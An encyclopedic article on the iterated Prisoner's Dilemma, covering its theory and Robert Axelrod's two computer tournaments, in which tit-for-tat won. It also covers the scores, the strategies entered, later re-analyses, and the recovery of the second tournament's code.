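# Axelrod's tournaments and the evolution of strategies in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

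## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma before 1979

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play many times and can base each move on earlier ones. Economists, political scientists and biologists use it to model cooperation when no authority enforces promises, as between rival firms, states in an arms race or animals that groom each other. In 1979 and 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated game against one another, and the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won both. Later researchers have repeated, extended and disputed that result, and many have studied which strategies spread when successful ones gain imitators or offspring. The people who entered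 programs in Axelrod's tournaments could draw on almost thirty years of theory and experiment.

### A single play

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the puzzle in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which studied game theory for its possible bearing on nuclear strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker then supplied the name and the story, to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess. Silence counts as cooperation (with the partner, not the police) and confession as defection. The Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, part of the manual for a software library that runs such tournaments, puts figures on the story. If both stay silent, each serves two years; if both confess, each serves four; if only one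 confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five. Subtracting the years from five gives the points that Axelrod used, with Row's points first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting alone (5); R, the reward, is for joint cooperation (3); P, the punishment, is for joint defection (1); and S, the sucker's payoff, is for cooperating alone (0). A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting in both cases. Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

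The repeated game needs a second condition, 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could match or beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's numbers, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would give each player 3.5, more than cooperation.

These conditions place few restrictions on the situations the game can model. Axelrod pointed out in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that the two players' payoffs need not be equal or even measurable in the same units. For example, a journalist may gain a leaked story, and the official who leaks it may gain a favourable article. The dilemma remains as long as each player ranks the four outcomes in the required order.

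Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) defines this concept, the central solution concept of game theory, as a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is optimal against the others. From joint cooperation, either player can gain 2 points by switching to defection. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can gain 1 by switching. From joint defection, a player who switches alone loses 1. Flood and Dresher seem to have valued the game because they doubted that Nash equilibria were the natural solutions of games, and in this one both players would be better off if they cooperated.

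### Repetition, with and without a known end

People who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate that people who meet only once do not. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because a cheat would lose future agreements worth more than the gain from cheating now. Game theorists could not yet state this idea precisely.

In the repeated game, a strategy is a rule that fixes what a player does after every possible history of play. In a two-round game, a strategy must specify an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. That makes five choices between cooperating and defecting, so there are 32 possible strategies. A three-round game has 21 such choices and 2,097,152 strategies.

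In theory, repetition does not help if both players know which round is the last. In the final round of a ten-round game, there is no later round to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Two players who follow it earn 10 points each, compared with 30 each for steady cooperation.

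Few people follow the backward induction argument and defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. One explanation is that the argument requires each player to be rational, certain that the other is rational, certain of the other's certainty, and so on. A player who even slightly suspects that the other might reciprocate can have good reason to cooperate for most of the game. The argument also requires that, after eight rounds of mutual cooperation, each player still expects the other to defect rationally in the ninth, even though it implies that rational players would never have cooperated that long.

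Most later work avoids the difficulty by leaving the end uncertain. After each round there is a fixed probability w that another follows. No round is certain to be the last, so backward induction has no starting point. This works only if the game has no maximum length. If both players knew that they could not meet more than a trillion times, the induction could start from the trillionth round, though it would be absurd to act on it. The same w can also represent impatience, with each round counting w times as much as the one before. Either way, one point in every round is worth 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w). With w = 0.9 that is 10 points, so 3 points in every round are worth 30.

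Cooperation can now be an equilibrium. Suppose both players use GRIM: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for ever. With w = 0.9 each expects 30 points. A player who defects against GRIM gets 5 at once and at most 1 in every round after that, which comes to 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. In general, cooperation holds if

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), or w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is one half. Below it, future payoffs carry too little weight for even GRIM's permanent retaliation to deter defection.

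Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither can gain by cooperating alone. The folk theorem describes an enormous range of other equilibria. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce and that gives each player more than P, the most he can guarantee himself in this game. These payoffs can be very unequal. Suppose Row and Column agree that both will cooperate in odd rounds and Row alone will defect in even ones, and that any departure from the pattern will trigger permanent defection by both. Row averages 4 points a round and Column 1.5, but Column has no reason to break the pattern, because permanent defection would leave her with 1.

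The economist Ken Binmore, in a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, dates the folk theorem to the early 1950s, when several authors proved it at about the same time. He was irritated to see Axelrod credited with showing that cooperation can be an equilibrium, which game theorists had known for a quarter of a century. The complaint is fair, but the theorem was of little use to anyone who had to play, because it shows that mutual cooperation, mutual defection and Column's bad bargain are all possible equilibria and gives no way to choose between them.

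Axelrod proved a related result: if w is large enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player does. The best reply to a player who always defects is always to defect, while the best reply to GRIM is never to defect. Since these replies differ from the first move, no single strategy can be best against both. In chess, by contrast, a master can safely assume that the opponent will make the most damaging move. A player who assumes this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma will defect, which leads the other player to defect too.

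### Strategies written as small machines

A strategy could in principle be as complicated as a long computer program, but the ones that matter most in the later history fit on a single line. A finite automaton is a strategy written as a fixed set of internal states, each with a move to play and a rule for the next state given what the other player has just done. The simplest have one state. ALLC always cooperates and ALLD always defects. With two states, one for cooperating (C) and one for defecting (D), there is room for the following strategies:

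| Strategy | Starts in | In C, other cooperates | In C, other defects | In D, other cooperates | In D, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | C | stay in C | go to D | go to C | stay in D |
| GRIM | C | stay in C | go to D | stay in D | stay in D |
| PAVLOV | C | stay in C | go to D | stay in D | go to C |

TFT, GRIM and PAVLOV all cooperate at first and respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. They differ only in when they return to cooperation. TFT does so as soon as the other player cooperates, so it cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. GRIM never does. PAVLOV does so after a round in which both players defected, because it repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. It is therefore also called win-stay, lose-shift. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah described this rule in their book *Prisoner's Dilemma*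 (1965) under the name SIMPLETON. Binmore prefers the name TAT-FOR-TIT for the version that starts with D, which defects until the other player defects too and only then begins to cooperate.

Five rounds of TFT against ALLD show how the table works:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT's move | C | D | D | D | D | |
| ALLD's move | D | D | D | D | D | |
| TFT's points | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
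| ALLD's points | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

TFT loses to ALLD by 5 points, all in the opening round, and the gap would be the same after five hundred rounds. GRIM would do the same. PAVLOV does much worse because it tries cooperation again after each joint defection, so it plays C, D, C, D, C and ends with 2 points against ALLD's 17. Still, ALLD earns only 9 points against TFT, whereas two TFT players would have earned 15 each over the same five rounds. Two ALLD players would have earned 5 each. Whether ALLD is a good choice therefore depends on which strategies one is likely to meet.

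### People and programmed opponents

Psychologists began studying the game in the 1950s because the data were easy to collect and unambiguous, with every choice either C or D. Some of their findings were unsurprising. Subjects cooperated more when the reward for joint cooperation was larger or the punishment for joint defection harsher, and less when the payoff for unreturned cooperation was lower. They also cooperated more when they could talk to their partner, and less when the instructions encouraged rivalry.

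In repeated play, average cooperation across many pairs usually fell at first, as if early attempts had disappointed people, and then rose again if the game went on long enough. But Rapoport and Chammah found that individual pairs tended to lock in, some on steady cooperation and others on steady defection, with few settling in between. In the terms of the folk theorem, different pairs ended at different equilibria. Even subjects who knew exactly how many rounds they would play often reached a tacit agreement to cooperate, although backward induction implies that they should defect in every round.

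Experimenters also replaced one player with a fixed program to see how people responded to a particular strategy. When the program always cooperated, roughly half the subjects cooperated in return and roughly half exploited it throughout. People cooperated more with TFT than with the other programs experimenters compared it with, and almost never noticed that it was repeating their own previous move. TFT was already well known by 1979. Axelrod called it probably the most widely known rule for playing the game, and cited a 1971 review by Stuart Oskamp for its good record with human partners. But a rule that gets cooperation from student volunteers may do less well against opponents who have studied the game.

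Biologists came to the problem through natural selection, which ought to remove any behaviour that helps others at a cost to the helper, at least among unrelated animals. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, the biologist Robert Trivers (1971) presented a model in which selection can work against a cheat that takes help and returns none. He applied it to cleaning symbioses (in which one animal picks parasites off another), warning cries in birds, and human beings. Repeated exchanges of favours can be described as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If a favour costs the giver c and benefits the receiver by a larger amount b, then T is b, R is b − c, P is 0 and S is −c, and both conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma hold. Trivers thus gave a reason to expect reciprocity in nature without assuming that the players can reason. He did not settle which form of reciprocity would do best, or how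 quickly a wronged partner should forgive.

By one estimate, more than a thousand articles on the Prisoner's Dilemma appeared in the 1960s and 1970s. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, judged that this literature offered limited help to someone who actually had to play. His book gives three reasons. The game had become "the E. coli of social psychology", but nearly all the laboratory subjects were seeing it for the first time and could hardly be expected to grasp its subtleties. Experienced politicians and business leaders knew what they were doing, but they moved slowly and in changing circumstances, and researchers had identified and analysed no more than a few dozen of their choices. Theorists tended to study variants that removed the dilemma, for instance by taxing defection or by letting one player's choice depend on the other's simultaneous choice.

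The judgement is a little hard on the experimenters, whose work with programmed opponents had already identified the rule that would win. But Axelrod was right that nobody had tested strategies against a field of opponents who understood the game. He wanted such players, and enough moves from each to measure how well they did, so he asked game theorists to submit strategies as computer programs.

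## The first tournament, 1979 to 1980

In *How to Promote Cooperation* (1992), Axelrod traced his interest in game theory to a concern with international politics, especially the risk of nuclear war. He wanted to know which of the many proposed ways of playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma worked best. The idea of a contest between programs came from computer chess. Axelrod (2014), in *How Political Science Can Enrich Other Disciplines*, recalled reading in high school about a checkers program that learned to improve its own play. After that he followed the development of chess programs and their tournaments. A tournament also addressed his complaint about the laboratory experiments, because every rule would face rules written by people who knew the game.

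Chess also led Axelrod to expect a complicated winner. In the Second World Computer Chess Championships, the least complex program had come last. Its author, Johann Joss of the technical university in Zurich, also entered Axelrod's tournament.

### Design

In 1979 Axelrod invited professional game theorists to take part, most of whom had published on game theory or the Prisoner's Dilemma. He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and added RANDOM, a program that cooperates or defects with equal probability on each move. The tournament was a round robin in which every program played every other program and a copy of itself. Each game lasted 200 moves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get steadier averages. The five runs of 120 pairings came to 120,000 moves.

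The entrants knew the rules in advance, including the length of the games and the presence of RANDOM. They also knew that programs would be ranked by their total points over all games, regardless of their opponents' scores. In a game of 200 moves, steady mutual cooperation earns each player 600 points, and steady mutual defection earns each 200. Because everyone knew which move was the last, backward induction implied defecting throughout, but none of the fourteen entries was ALLD.

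Axelrod had also sent the entrants a report on a preliminary tournament, in which TFT had come second, and on a variant of it, in which TFT had come first. Many entrants started from TFT and tried to improve on it. Anatol Rapoport, who co-wrote the 1965 book that described PAVLOV, submitted TFT unchanged.

### The scores

TFT won with an average of 504 points a game. It was the shortest entry, with four program statements. The longest, with 77, finished last of the fourteen, scoring higher than only RANDOM. But length did not generally predict rank. The runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, had 41 statements, and Joss's program, with five, came twelfth.

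Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect, and for this tournament he also counted programs that cooperated until the last few moves. The eight nice entries took the first eight places, with averages between 472 and 504. James Graaskamp's program was the best of the others with an average of 401, followed by Leslie Downing's with 391, and RANDOM came last with 276.

When two nice programs met, they cooperated until almost the end and earned about 600 points each. Every nice program had eight such games out of fifteen, counting the one against a copy of itself. A program that defected early lost most of these points, because few entries forgave readily. The eight nice entries raised one another's averages, and each would have scored less in a field with fewer nice opponents.

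The games among the nice programs had almost no effect on how those programs ranked relative to one another. The table below shows the points each nice program earned against different parts of the field, added up from Axelrod's published scores.

| Program | 8 nice programs | DOWNING | GRAASKAMP | Other 5 | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 4,790 | 597 | 597 | 1,584 | 504.5 |
| TIDEMAN AND CHIERUZZI | 4,793 | 601 | 310 | 1,803 | 500.4 |
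| NYDEGGER | 4,790 | 158 | 433 | 1,907 | 485.5 |
| GROFMAN | 4,789 | 309 | 376 | 1,754 | 481.9 |
| SHUBIK | 4,790 | 271 | 348 | 1,802 | 480.7 |
| STEIN AND RAPOPORT | 4,794 | 200 | 319 | 1,853 | 477.8 |
| FRIEDMAN | 4,790 | 207 | 307 | 1,798 | 473.4 |
| DAVIS | 4,790 | 194 | 307 | 1,786 | 471.8 |

The leaders' totals against the nice programs differ by at most 5 points, but their scores range from 158 to 601 against DOWNING and from 307 to 597 against GRAASKAMP. Axelrod called these two programs kingmakers because they did not do well but largely decided the order of the leaders.

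DOWNING was the more important of the two and the most unusual entry in the field. It keeps running estimates of p, the probability that the other player cooperates after DOWNING has cooperated, and q, the probability that the other player cooperates after DOWNING has defected. It then chooses the course with the best long-run payoff. With Axelrod's payoffs, steady cooperation should earn 3p points a move and steady defection 1 + 4q. An opponent that cooperates only in return for cooperation has a high p and a low q, so cooperation earns more. If p and q are about equal, the opponent is unresponsive and defection earns more. DOWNING starts with both at one half, which gives 1.5 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so it defects on the first two moves.

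The rest of the game depended on the reply to those two defections. TFT defects on moves two and three. If DOWNING cooperates on move three, both players cooperate from move four on. Each then has 6 points from the first three moves and 591 from the remaining 197, for a total of 597, which is what both scored. FRIEDMAN, which is GRIM under its author's name, never cooperates again after the first defection, and scored 207 against DOWNING. Axelrod described it as the least forgiving and the lowest-scoring of the nice programs, although DAVIS is 1.6 points lower in his table.

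TFT took fewer points from the other five opponents than any other nice program did. Against RANDOM it scored 441, the lowest of all fifteen programs, while FRIEDMAN scored 598. FRIEDMAN defects for good after RANDOM's first defection, which is the right response to an opponent that doesn't react to its moves, whereas TFT cooperates again each time RANDOM happens to cooperate. If DOWNING and GRAASKAMP had not entered, the remaining scores would have put TFT last among the eight nice programs. TFT did well with DOWNING because it punished defection at once and then stopped. But only two of its fourteen opponents rewarded this strongly enough to lift TFT to the top, and it finished 4 points a game ahead of Tideman and Chieruzzi's program.

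### An echo between TFT and JOSS

Johann Joss's program shows why early defection cost so much. Like TFT, JOSS always defects after the other player has defected. After the other player has cooperated, it cooperates nine times in ten and defects once in ten. It is TFT with an occasional attempt to take 5 points instead of 3. Axelrod printed one of its games against TFT in full:

| Move | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … | 24 | 25 | 26–200 |
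|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | C | C | D | C | D | … | C | D | D |
| JOSS | C | D | C | D | C | … | D | D | D |

On move 6 JOSS defects unprovoked. On move 7 TFT copies that defection, while JOSS copies TFT's cooperation on move 6. They continue to alternate, with JOSS defecting on even moves and TFT on odd ones, until move 25, when JOSS again defects at random instead of cooperating. Both programs have now defected on the same move, and because both always answer defection with defection, neither cooperates again.

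Each player earns 15 points in the first five moves. They then alternate for 19 moves, in which JOSS exploits TFT ten times and TFT exploits JOSS nine times, giving JOSS 50 points and TFT 45. Each player earns 1 point per move for the last 176 moves, so TFT ends with 236 and JOSS with 241. Over their five games, TFT averaged 225 and JOSS 230. Steady cooperation would have given each player 600 per game.

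This game was typical. JOSS has a one-in-ten chance of defecting unprovoked at each opportunity, so its first such defection comes after about ten moves on average. During the alternation, it has an opportunity only every second move, so the next random defection comes about twenty moves later. In most games between the two, well over half the moves are therefore joint defections.

Axelrod used this game to distinguish three levels of analysis. The direct effect of JOSS's defection is a gain of 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. The indirect effect is that TFT retaliates, and JOSS then loses 3 points on the next move. The third effect is that JOSS retaliates against the retaliation, and so is punished repeatedly for its own original defection. Many entrants had considered the first two effects but overlooked the third. JOSS outscored TFT in their match but came twelfth in the tournament,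 with 304 points a game.

### Programs that would have won

After the tournament Axelrod tested other programs against the same field and found three that would have beaten TFT's 504 points:

| Program | Average in the first tournament's field |
|---|---|
| REVISED DOWNING | 542 |
| TIT FOR TWO TATS | 532 |
| LOOK AHEAD | 520 |
| TFT (actual winner) | 504 |

TIT FOR TWO TATS defects only if the other player has defected on both of the previous two moves. Axelrod had sent it to every invited contestant as a sample entry, so anyone could have won by submitting it. Its advantage is easiest to see against JOSS. Because it ignores single defections, it starts no echo, and while it cooperates it earns 3 points on nine moves out of ten, an average of 2.7. Over 200 moves that is more than 500 points, compared with TFT's 225. JOSS does better still, with about 3.2 points a move, but this doesn't hurt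 TIT FOR TWO TATS in the ranking unless JOSS does as well against everyone else.

LOOK AHEAD had won the preliminary tournament, which the entrants had read about. Its design borrowed from chess programs. REVISED DOWNING differs from DOWNING only in assuming at the start that the other player is responsive. This change removes DOWNING's two opening defections and would have moved it from tenth place to first.

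In the abstract of his 1980 article, Axelrod used these findings to advise players to cooperate as long as the other side does, be somewhat forgiving, and be optimistic about the other side's responsiveness. He thought the experts had been too competitive for their own good. The results of the unsubmitted programs support this view, but Axelrod already knew the fifteen opponents and could look for rules that suited them. A program as lenient as TIT FOR TWO TATS can also be exploited by anyone who expects to meet it. Axelrod accepted that a single tournament could not settle the matter, so he held a second.

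### Other formats, criteria and payoffs

The 2025 study *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* reports that the first tournament's source code is lost and that the published report is the only surviving record. Critics have therefore had to work from the printed scores. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used them to ask whether TFT would still have won under different rules. Their first author, Amnon Rapoport, had entered the 1979 tournament with William Stein, and their program came sixth. A different Rapoport, Anatol, submitted TFT.

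They first looked at the format, dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five. Each group played a round robin, and the three winners played another in the final. They worked through all 756,756 groupings. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0% of them, Stein and Rapoport's 24.8% and TFT 11.0%, just ahead of NYDEGGER and GROFMAN with about 10% each. TFT reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of groupings, but usually lost it.

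The reason lies in the last two moves. The printed scores are consistent with Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and Stein and Rapoport's program both cooperating with nice opponents for 198 moves and then defecting twice. Against TFT, this gives the defector 594 + 5 + 1 = 600 points and TFT 594 + 0 + 1 = 595. If one of these two programs meets two steady cooperators in the final, and each program also plays its copy as in the original tournament, the late defector gets 600 + 600 + 596 = 1,796 points and each of the others gets 600 + 600 + 595 = 1,795. Finals were often decided by a single point out of about 1,800, and when three steady cooperators met, all three tied and the winner was picked at random.

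The result shows how little separated the leading programs once the weaker ones were removed, but it is a weaker guide to long relationships, since a late defection works only if the players know which move is the last. TFT's first place did depend on Axelrod's format. The re-analysis also confirms Axelrod's point about niceness, because the eight nice programs won 99.7% of the groupings.

Rapoport and colleagues then changed the criterion from points to matches won, as in most sports. TFT won no matches. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 11, and FELD, which ranked eleventh on points with an average of 328, won 12. Across the fifteen programs, the rank correlation between points and wins was −0.103, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 competition with 223 programs and occasional random errors, the correlation was −0.45.

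Axelrod explained why TFT cannot win a match. A player outscores an opponent only by defecting alone more often than the opponent does. TFT defects only after the other player has defected, so it never gets ahead, and at worst it finishes 5 points behind. It would therefore have won no matches against any set of opponents.

Whether it counts against TFT depends on what the players want. The instructions were to maximise total points, and Axelrod wrote in his 1984 book that the proper goal was the highest possible score over all one's interactions. Rapoport and colleagues complain that he never defined effective play, but this passage comes close to a definition. He also had an answer to Roy Behr, who had rescored the tournament by relative gains in 1981. If a player cares only about the difference between the two scores, the four payoffs become 5 for defecting alone, 0 for joint cooperation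 or joint defection, and −5 for cooperating alone. The players' interests are then completely opposed, ALLD is the best strategy whatever the value of w, and there is no longer a dilemma. Counting wins has a similar effect, since no opponent can outscore ALLD.

The comparison with sport is weak for the same reason. Goals matter to a football team because they win matches, whereas points in the Prisoner's Dilemma stand for what the player wants. Two firms that both make a large profit have done well, even if one makes slightly more. Rapoport and colleagues make a stronger point when they suggest, based on the program descriptions, that many entrants had tried to win each match despite the instructions. Axelrod had made much the same criticism of the entrants.

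Rapoport and colleagues' last objection is about the payoffs. They propose a game with payoffs of 200, 1, −1 and −200, which still satisfies both conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma. TFT would then lose as many points from a single unprovoked defection on the last move as it could earn in 200 rounds of cooperation. They conjecture that TFT might not win under these payoffs, but did not test this.

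They cite a set of much larger tournaments as evidence. Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered every deterministic strategy with a given length of memory, so he did not have to choose whom to invite. He ran each field under 17 sets of payoffs and named two winners, the strategy with the most points against the whole field and the survivor of a knockout. In the knockout, strategies scoring below average dropped out and the rest were scored again, until one remained or all the survivors tied.

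In the smallest of these fields, strategies respond only to the other player's last move, so there are eight of them. ALLD had the most points under all 17 sets of payoffs. TFT won the knockout under the eight sets where T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, did not exceed P − S, the gain from defecting against a defector. ALLD won it under the other nine. With Axelrod's payoffs the two gains are 2 and 1, so ALLD won the knockout.

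The winners changed again when strategies could remember more. When strategies could also take account of their own last move, there were 32 of them, and TFT and GRIM tied for first in the knockout under Axelrod's payoffs. With memory of the other player's last two moves there were 128 strategies, and TFT was no longer among the winners under those payoffs. The only strategy left defected on the first move, cooperated on the second, and after that cooperated only if the other player had cooperated two moves earlier and defected on the last one. When P was raised from 1 to 2, TFT returned as one of four joint winners. In the largest field, with 32,768 strategies, Kretz could not get stable results for some payoffs even after 30,000 moves.

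Kretz's fields contain many strategies that no expert would submit, so they cannot show how Axelrod's fifteen programs would have fared under other payoffs. Testing that would require rebuilding the programs from the descriptions in the 1980 report. But his results make it unlikely that payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 especially favored TFT, because it lost under them, among others, in the field of eight.

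## The second tournament, 1980, and its reproduction in 2025

Before the second tournament, Axelrod gave every contestant a full report on the first, including the result, his analysis of the entrants' mistakes and the programs that would have beaten TFT. Each contestant knew that the others had read it. Axelrod expected this to produce a more sophisticated field, and so a better guide to how to play. He reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) that TFT won again.

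### Design

The second tournament drew 62 entries, four times as many as the first, from the United States, Canada, Britain, Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand. Axelrod invited the game theorists from the first tournament to try again, but he found most of the contestants through announcements in journals for users of small computers. The contestants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. With RANDOM there were 63 programs. The round-robin format and the payoffs did not change.

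The main change was to hide the length of the games from contestants, so that programs could not plan to defect on the last moves, as some had in the first round. Axelrod told contestants that each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so w was 0.99654. At that rate, half of all games end within 200 moves and the average game lasts about 289. He actually drew five lengths at random before play began and used them for every pair: 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves. These averaged 151, much shorter than contestants had reason to expect. His 1980 article lists only four of the five lengths, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* infers the 156 from the reported average. The notes to his 1984 book give all five.

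Scores are averages over the five games. Steady joint cooperation earns 453 points and steady joint defection earns 151.

### TFT wins again

Contestants could submit any program, including someone else's, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted TFT. It came first with 434.73 points, ahead of programs by Danny Champion (433.88) and Otto Borufsen (431.77). RANDOM came 62nd, and Roger Hotz's program came last with 220.50.

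TFT was again the shortest entry, with five Fortran statements against Champion's 16 and Borufsen's 77. But across all entries, program length had no significant relation to success. Professors did no better than hobbyists, and Americans did no better than foreigners.

The 39 nice programs among the 62 entries generally did much better than the rest. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, and fourteen of the bottom fifteen were not. The exception near the top was Paul Harrington's program in eighth place, a variant of TFT that always defects on move 37 and then defects more and more often unless the opponent retaliates at once. The exception near the bottom was GRIM, which James Friedman had entered again and which came 52nd.

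Because the programs didn't know which move would be last, two nice programs always cooperated to the end and earned 453 points each. Every nice program therefore got the same score from the same 39 opponents, counting its own copy, and the order among them depended entirely on their games against the other 24. TFT's average against those 24, calculated from its total, was about 405 points, so even the opponents that defected first usually ended up cooperating with it for most of the game.

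### Programs that probed their opponents

Contestants drew different lessons from the first report. Many followed its advice to be nice and forgiving. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered TIT FOR TWO TATS, and two people, including Leslie Downing, entered REVISED DOWNING. Either program would have won the first tournament. Other contestants expected a forgiving field and tried to exploit it.

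David Gladstein's TESTER defects on the first move to see how the opponent reacts. If the opponent ever defects, TESTER cooperates and then plays TFT for the rest of the game. If the opponent keeps cooperating, TESTER cooperates on moves two and three and then defects on every other move. Its games against TFT and TIT FOR TWO TATS begin as follows:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
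| TESTER | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| TFT | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| | | | | | | | | |
| TESTER | D | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| TIT FOR TWO TATS | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

Against TESTER, TFT gets 0 points on move one, 5 on move two and 3 on every later move, for a total of 452, one point less than full cooperation would give. TIT FOR TWO TATS never retaliates, because TESTER never defects twice in a row, and it gets 3 points on about half the moves. Over the five game lengths, TIT FOR TWO TATS averages 227.4 points and TESTER averages 603.4.

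REVISED DOWNING got the same 227.4. It estimated that TESTER cooperated slightly more than half the time after REVISED DOWNING cooperated, so it kept cooperating. One defection would have ended the exploitation, but it never defected against TESTER. TIT FOR TWO TATS finished 24th, and the two copies of REVISED DOWNING finished 38th and 40th.

Champion's program shows how little retaliation was needed to stop TESTER. It cooperates for ten moves whatever happens and then plays TFT for the next fifteen. TESTER exploits it five times in the first ten moves, but stops when Champion's program defects on move eleven. Champion's program scores only 12 points less against TESTER than TFT does.

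Craig Feathers's TRANQUILIZER usually cooperates for the first dozen or two dozen moves and then tries an unprovoked defection. If the opponent goes on cooperating, the defections become more frequent. As long as TRANQUILIZER averages at least 2.25 points a move, it never defects twice in a row or on more than a quarter of the moves. TFT earned 446 points against it, and TIT FOR TWO TATS earned 390.

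The two exploitative programs, TRANQUILIZER and TESTER, came only 27th and 46th, and each did better than TFT against fewer than a third of the field. TESTER gained heavily from lenient opponents but provoked others into punishing it at length. Against Robert Adams's program, which came 35th, its score was 292 points below TFT's and barely above what constant mutual defection would have given.

### Five opponents that predict the ranking

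The full table of results had 3,969 entries, too many to show why one program beat another. Axelrod therefore looked for a few opponents whose games would predict a program's average against all 63. He used stepwise regression, a statistical method that picks out the most useful predictors, and found that five were enough. With S₆ standing for a program's score against the program that came sixth, and so on, his formula for the predicted tournament score T is:

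T = 120.0 + 0.202 S₆ + 0.198 S₃₀ + 0.110 S₃₅ + 0.072 S₄₆ + 0.086 S₂₇

He called these five the representatives. The table gives their weights and the scores of two programs against them.

| Representative | Weight | TFT's score | TIT FOR TWO TATS' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graaskamp and Katzen's program (6th) | 0.202 | 453 | 453 |
| REVISED STATE TRANSITION (30th) | 0.198 | 453 | 453 |
| Robert Adams's program (35th) | 0.110 | 453 | 453 |
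| TESTER (46th) | 0.072 | 452 | 227.4 |
| TRANQUILIZER (27th) | 0.086 | 446 | 390 |

A single opponent makes up 1/63, or 0.016, of a program's average score. TESTER's weight in the formula is more than four times that, because programs that did badly against TESTER also tended to do badly against other opponents. By the formula, TIT FOR TWO TATS lost about 16 points of its average through the weakness TESTER exposed and another 5 through the one TRANQUILIZER exposed, which together account for 21 of the 27 points by which it trailed TFT.

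The first three representatives are nice, so every nice program earned exactly 453 points against each of them. These three separated the nice programs from most of the others. REVISED STATE TRANSITION, for example, estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes, and plays whatever would score highest if those estimates were right. Harrington's program defected so often that these estimates no longer favored cooperation, and it earned 37 fewer points against REVISED STATE TRANSITION than TFT did. TESTER and TRANQUILIZER separated the nice programs from one another by how readily they retaliated.

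The predicted scores correlated with the actual ones at r = 0.979, so the five representatives accounted for 96% of the variance. They do not explain who came first, because the formula underestimated TFT by 13.3 points and Champion's program by 13.4, and the two programs finished less than one point apart.

Axelrod also used the representatives to test whether TFT would have won against a different mixture of opponents. He treated each representative as standing for a group of similar opponents, with a sixth group for whatever the formula left unexplained. He then recalculated the scores six times, each time making a different group five times as large. TFT won five of these hypothetical tournaments. In the other, which enlarged the group represented by REVISED STATE TRANSITION, it came second to Robert Leyland's program, which had come 49th in the real tournament. Leyland's program cooperates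 at first and then tests how much defection its opponent will tolerate. Against REVISED STATE TRANSITION, it earned 90 points more than TFT did.

Axelrod concluded that TFT's victory was very robust, but the test changes only the proportions of opponents already present and adds no new kind of opponent. In 1987 he again used representatives, this time eight, as opponents for strategies that a genetic algorithm produced.

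### The surviving code

The second tournament is the only well-known one whose full original source code is available, according to *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016). When Vincent Knight, a mathematician at Cardiff University, asked Axelrod in 2015 what remained, Axelrod pointed him to the second round's code, which was online. Knight's collaborator Owen Campbell then got the old Fortran to run inside Axelrod-Python, a software library for such tournaments, as Knight recounts in *A new preprint* (2025).

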